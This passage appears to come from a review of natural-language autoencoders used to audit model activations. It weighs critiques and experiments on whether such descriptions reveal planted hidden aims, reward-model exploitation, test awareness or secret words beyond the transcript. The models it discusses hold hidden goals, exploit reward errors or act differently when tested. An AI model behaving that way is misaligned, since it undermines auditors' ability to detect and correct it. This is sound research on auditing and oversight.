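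A researcher could help distinguish these possibilities by making the same push and then asking the model which numbers earn a reward. If its answer changed too, a mere tendency to produce odd numbers would be a poor explanation. Distinguishing a belief from a representation of the instructions is harder, but it may not matter for many purposes. An auditor could learn from either whether the model takes the reward into account.

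Their objection to the results on test awareness matters more in practice. Making a prompt more realistic lowered the measured awareness, but it would also lower activity in a state that responds only to artificial wording or benchmark formatting. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by comparing clumsy, artificial prompts that clearly come from real users with entirely natural-looking tests that include a clear statement that they are tests. A state that represents being tested should respond to the statement, while one that represents artificial wording should respond to the clumsy prompts.

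### The defence: use descriptions to form hypotheses

The developers use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and confirm them by other methods, as with the replies in Russian. They don't treat reconstruction as proof. If a separate test confirms a description, it doesn't matter where the description came from.

Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the separate test is missing where people need it most, for models in public use. Developers can plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether an auditor finds it, but nobody can look up the real aims of a model that the public uses.

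That is a serious difficulty, but probably less absolute than they suggest, because an auditor can test the consequences of a hypothesis about a hidden aim. If an NLA suggests that a model is exploiting errors in its reward model, an auditor can look for other errors of the same kind and predict what the model will do when it meets them. Several successful predictions would support the hypothesis even though nobody can observe the aim. An isolated remark that a scenario feels constructed should count as much weaker evidence if it comes with no prediction.

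Šekrst and Geld recommend that reports separate statements that identify an activation from statements about what it does, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. An auditor can test such a hypothesis with little effort by editing the statement and rebuilding the activation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the statement. If it does change, the auditor can push the target model in the direction of the change and see whether it behaves as the edited statement predicts. For an audit with serious consequences, they would require a statement to pass this test before it is included in the record.

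They would also publish the error rate for claims that people can check, and treat it as a minimum for claims that people can't. That rate would be useful, but it may not be a minimum, because the error rate for claims about processing could be much higher or much lower than the rate for claims about the text.

### Tell a true description from a close rival

Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying and describing, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor turned each of two competing descriptions into an activation, and the description whose activation was closer to the real activation won.

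The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Another model then wrote alternatives that each changed a single claim in the original, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in the description of a conversation about trademark rules. The original beat these only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

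The reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a single false claim. A rival explanation with one false claim increased the reconstruction's error, measured as the angle between activations, by 0.06 degrees on average. A light rewording that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation increased it by almost 24.

Private codes don't seem to explain the result. When a model that hadn't trained with the NLA reworded the descriptions, the loss was typically only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. But for about one rewording in 20, the loss was more than a quarter of that distance, and a reader couldn't have identified those rewordings from the text.

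Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true, but other audits found that most specific claims by NLAs for this model are false. If an original claim was already wrong, its rival replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason to expect the original to win. The 60.2% is therefore a poor measure of how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. It is better evidence for Dingeto's finding that a single specific claim rarely affects the reconstruction. The test also doesn't cover claims about what the model was planning, because all the rivals concerned the content of the conversation.

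### Does the verbaliser merely restate the input?

A summary of a conversation is enough to distinguish it from 40 others, so an NLA could do very well at identification without revealing anything beyond what the conversation contains. Denamganaï reports that Anurin found that released NLAs largely summarise their input and invent many quotations. Another model's reconstructor could still use these summaries, though it lost roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Denamganaï also reports that Li and colleagues found that someone with only the transcript can solve the existing tests of methods that put activations into words, and that the models writing the descriptions often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's.

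An auditor can train a reconstructor on the input text itself to measure how well an NLA could score just by restating that text. Bazzani and Mossing did this for an NLA that read activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Its descriptions copied an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text, compared with about three for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens, without a description, explained 64% of the variance. The NLA explained about 80%, so most of its score could be matched using text that was already readable in the transcript.

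In a quick follow-up to the false-start experiment, a researcher taught a verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. It quoted poorly after the warm start, but after reinforcement learning it explained 67% of the variance, the same as an ordinary NLA trained alongside it. By then it was inventing passages in the style of the text instead of quoting it. For a quotation from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it produced an old-fashioned speech about friendship that ended with the correct words, "it will be better for".

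Restating the input can't explain everything in the descriptions, though. Torrielli and colleagues used three copies of each of four open models. Each copy had been trained, with other researchers' method, to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word, and used an NLA for the original model to describe the activations. At positions where the text was identical across copies, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

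This is strong evidence that an NLA can reveal something that isn't in the transcript, even when its verbaliser was never trained on the altered model. But the secret was a single word that training had made important throughout the conversation. Finding it is much easier than working out why a model made a particular decision, and an auditor can't tell from the word alone how the model was using it.
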